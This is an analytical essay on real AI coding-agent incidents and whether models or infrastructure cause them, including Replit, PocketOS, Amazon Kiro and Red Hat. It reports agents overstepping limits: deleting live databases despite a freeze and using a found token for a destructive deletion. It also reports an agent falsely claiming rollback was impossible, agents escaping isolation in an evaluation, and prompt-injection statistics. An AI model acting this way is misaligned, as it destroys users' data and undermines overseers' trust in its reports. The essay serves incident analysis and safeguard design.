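Real incidents are the easiest way to examine whether infrastructure causes more failures than the model does. Most available accounts come from the victim or from a company whose product was involved, and the two often disagree. The useful details are similar in each case: what the agent was doing, what it could reach, what records existed, how recovery went, and which single control would have prevented or limited the damage.

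### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after some of its queries returned empty results.

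The agent had kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The code freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr also hadn't realised that the app used one database for development and live data, so an agent that was supposedly experimenting could reach the live data.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. As The Stack points out, Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes, but the agent didn't have access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks. Lemkin recovered the data manually. The agent also said it had "panicked", an explanation many people repeated. This is no more trustworthy than what it said about the rollback, because the model generated both after the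 event, and a log of the commands it ran would be better evidence.

Replit responded by giving each app separate development and live databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default. That control alone would have prevented the loss, however badly the agent behaved in development.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, doing a routine task in a test environment. A credential didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds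 and removed both the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete storage. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed but the setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Most of the narrower tokens he lists limit where a token works, for instance to one project, and only the kind for outside apps limits what it can do. So a token confined to PocketOS's live project could probably still have deleted the live volume.

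Recovery took about three days. Crane first restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars whose bookings no longer existed, and Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway kept off-site backups for disasters, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently in full.

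Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the same delay to those requests. Had the delay been in place, the model could still have deleted the volume with the same token, but Crane could have restored it that afternoon.

The chief executives of Replit and Railway both said such a deletion shouldn't have been possible, in effect accepting that their platforms were at fault. Crane also blames Cursor and Railway, and stresses that PocketOS used a flagship model with explicit safety rules. But the agent wrote in its "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Such confessions prove little, but a more careful model would have checked or asked first.

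### Amazon and Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their Amazon cloud spending, stopped working in one region. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access controls, "not AI".

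These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It describes a role with the wrong permissions and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The permissions would have allowed that, but the Financial Times attributes the decision to delete a working environment to Kiro. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in attributing the problem to the permissions rather than the tool.

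Outsiders can't settle the matter because the record isn't public. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon never released its internal report, and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon calls the interruption brief and says no customer asked about it. It also denies that a second reported incident happened.

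PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson as saying that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action. If so, somebody either changed that setting or approved the action. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so one person's approval was presumably enough before the outage. A second reviewer would probably have helped more than any other control, but only if that person had read the request properly.

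### Forty-three tickets

Red Hat's support agent, whose $4,000 billing error came up earlier, also created dozens of duplicate tickets without any bad decision by a model. The agent sent a ticketing system a request to open a case. The system created the ticket, but its reply timed out, so the agent framework sent the request again. This kept happening, and by 6 a.m. there were 43 tickets, each of which had triggered an automatic email. The support team spent the morning closing duplicates and apologizing.

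Red Hat says the retry code worked correctly and blames the lack of any record of whether the first request had succeeded. An idempotency key would have prevented every duplicate, but the retry code was also at fault, because it repeated an unsafe action 42 times and left 43 tickets. A limit of three retries would have left four.

Red Hat names no company and calls its examples "the kind of thing that happens", so the night it describes may combine several incidents. But the mechanism is realistic, since automatic retries also caused many duplicates in the fault-injection experiments.

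The other two failures from that night did involve the model. In the billing error, the prompt contained the right account and the model selected a different one, yet Red Hat writes that this "wasn't a model failure". In the third failure, the agent told a customer that the company accepted returns for 90 days, when the limit was 30. The customer returned a $280 product on day 47, and the company honoured the agent's promise. Red Hat blames missing guardrails, and software that compared answers with the written policy might well have caught the mistake. But Red Hat sells infrastructure, and it would be just as accurate to describe both failures as model errors.

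### When the model gets the blame

Between August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. The cause was three faults in the software that serves the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst hour. Anthropic attributed the complaints to "infrastructure bugs alone", in a passage that Willison quotes.

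If the invoice agent's 200 calls had been misrouted at that rate, 32 would have gone to the wrong servers. The trace would have shown the usual model name and marked each call "ok", and the team would probably have blamed the model or started rewriting the prompt. Narrower permissions and better backups would have made no difference. The customer's only useful control would have been regular tests on recorded invoices, and even those might have missed the faults, since Anthropic itself took too long to notice them.

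Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes in Claude Code and related products. This time the problem was in the harness, and customers who called the model directly were unaffected.

| Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 7 April |
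| 26 March: clear old reasoning once after an idle hour | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things | 10 April |
| 16 April: an instruction to keep replies short | One evaluation fell by 3% | 20 April |

Only the second is clearly an infrastructure bug. The first was a deliberate trade of quality for speed, and the third was a change to the prompt, which belongs to the core pipeline. The bug would be a serious problem for unattended work, because an agent that waits more than an hour for a manager's approval is idle long enough to trigger it. It got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of tests, and took more than a week to find. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, so a better model might have prevented this infrastructure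 failure.

### Sorting the causes

Some incidents blamed on agents may not have involved one. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of a reality show. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error with no AI involved. A backup had also failed, and a working one would have saved the season whether a person or an agent deleted it. The raw footage survived, but recutting it pushed the premiere into 2027.

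The table sorts the six main cases by cause:

| Case | Bad decision by the model | Excess access | Missing record | Missing backup | Control that would have prevented or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Yes | Not the main problem | No, though the agent denied having one | A separate live database |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Not the main problem | No, but it took three days to restore | A 48-hour delay on deletions |
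| Kiro | Reported by the Financial Times, disputed by Amazon | Yes | No public one | Unknown | A second reviewer |
| 43 tickets | No | No | Yes | Not relevant | An idempotency key |
| Claude, 2025 | No | No | Nothing alerted customers | Not relevant | Regular tests of the live service |
| TV4 | No AI involved, according to TV4 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | A working backup |

In the two database cases, and probably at Amazon, the model chose the harmful action and the infrastructure permitted it. Removing either cause would have prevented the loss. The controls in the last column are all infrastructure, but this is partly because a company can add a delay or a reviewer the next day and can't build a model with better judgement.

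In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that the agents had been able to communicate with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated.

A larger sample also suggests that incidents often have two causes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They identified the model as a cause in 168 and the harness in 218. Because those counts add up to 386, at least 96 reports, a third of the total, must involve both, and as many as 168 could.

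Harness failures are the most common in this count, but the sample is skewed towards them. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness, such as a gap in a filter, that had not demonstrably hurt anybody, and such reports are naturally about the harness. GitHub issues, where users mostly ask developers to fix software, account for 205 of the reports, including some of those 83. The categories are also debatable. In 28 reports, the agent broke an instruction that had dropped out of its context when the harness shortened a long session. Zhong and colleagues count these as model failures, though they note that a better model alone couldn't fix the problem.

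Some of the model's mistakes were very small. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads that character as a shortcut for the home directory. The harness should have been able to stop this, but most filters check the text of a command rather than its effect, so blocking the usual delete command achieves little if the agent can delete the same file with a line of Python.

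Zhong and colleagues therefore built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent see and undo what each command did. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The filesystem helped agents see their mistakes without any improvement in the models themselves. The invoice agent could use it for its files, but not for its payments.

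### Attacks and accidents

Public catalogs of agent incidents give very different impressions depending on which entries one counts. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in actual use. Of those 72, 62 had no attacker and two were prompt injections. The most common harm was lost data, with 32 cases. Across all 199 incidents, the most common root cause is an instruction from an untrusted source, as in prompt injection, with 82 cases. However, 89 of the 199 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products.

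For a company like the invoice firm, this suggests that agents' own mistakes have so far caused documented harm more often than attacks have. It would still be rash to relax about attacks, because they may be underreported. A thief who tricks an agent into leaking a password has good reason to keep quiet, while founders who lose a database tend to write about it soon afterward.

Test suites for agents tend to focus on attacks. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 records, of which 92 are failures without an attacker. It compares them with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests, all of which involve an attacker. An agent could pass every test and still delete a database because a query returned no results.

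### What the reports leave out

Nobody knows how many agent runs ended without harm. Zhong and colleagues' sample has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but this doesn't show that Copilot is safer. Claude Code may have had more users in the period, or users who gave it harder jobs or were quicker to file bug reports. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry can't give failure rates or show how well a safeguard works.

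In their data on generative systems that acted themselves, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involve actual harm, compared with 8% for agents that need approval. Much of this gap may reflect who reported what rather than the effect of approvals, because the catalog mixes real accidents with vulnerabilities that researchers reported before anyone got hurt. The approval group contains only two records of the kinds that usually involve harm, while the autonomous group has 33. The overall share of harmful records also depends on the sources, rising from 24% to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analyses 695 incidents, found all 12 of its kinds of failure at both low and high levels of autonomy.

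Incident reports also can't show whether the model or the infrastructure matters more, even when they are accurate. Suppose an agent tries something destructive in one run out of 10,000, and safeguards stop nine of every ten attempts. In ten million runs, there are 1,000 attempts and 100 losses. All 100 reports will describe both a bad decision and a missing or failed safeguard, because a loss requires both. Halving either the model's bad decisions or the share that safeguards miss would cut the losses to 50. The 900 stopped attempts would help show how much safeguards contribute, but people rarely publish reports of damage that was prevented or quickly undone.

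Quiet failures are also missing from public reports. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Most users in the sample noticed the damage immediately, but people who never notice damage don't report it. Losses that make headlines like TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* are large, sudden and visible. The Hartley payment was none of these, and neither is a scheduled run that never starts. If such failures are common, the public record understates them, and readers can't tell from it whether most come from the model or from the software around it.
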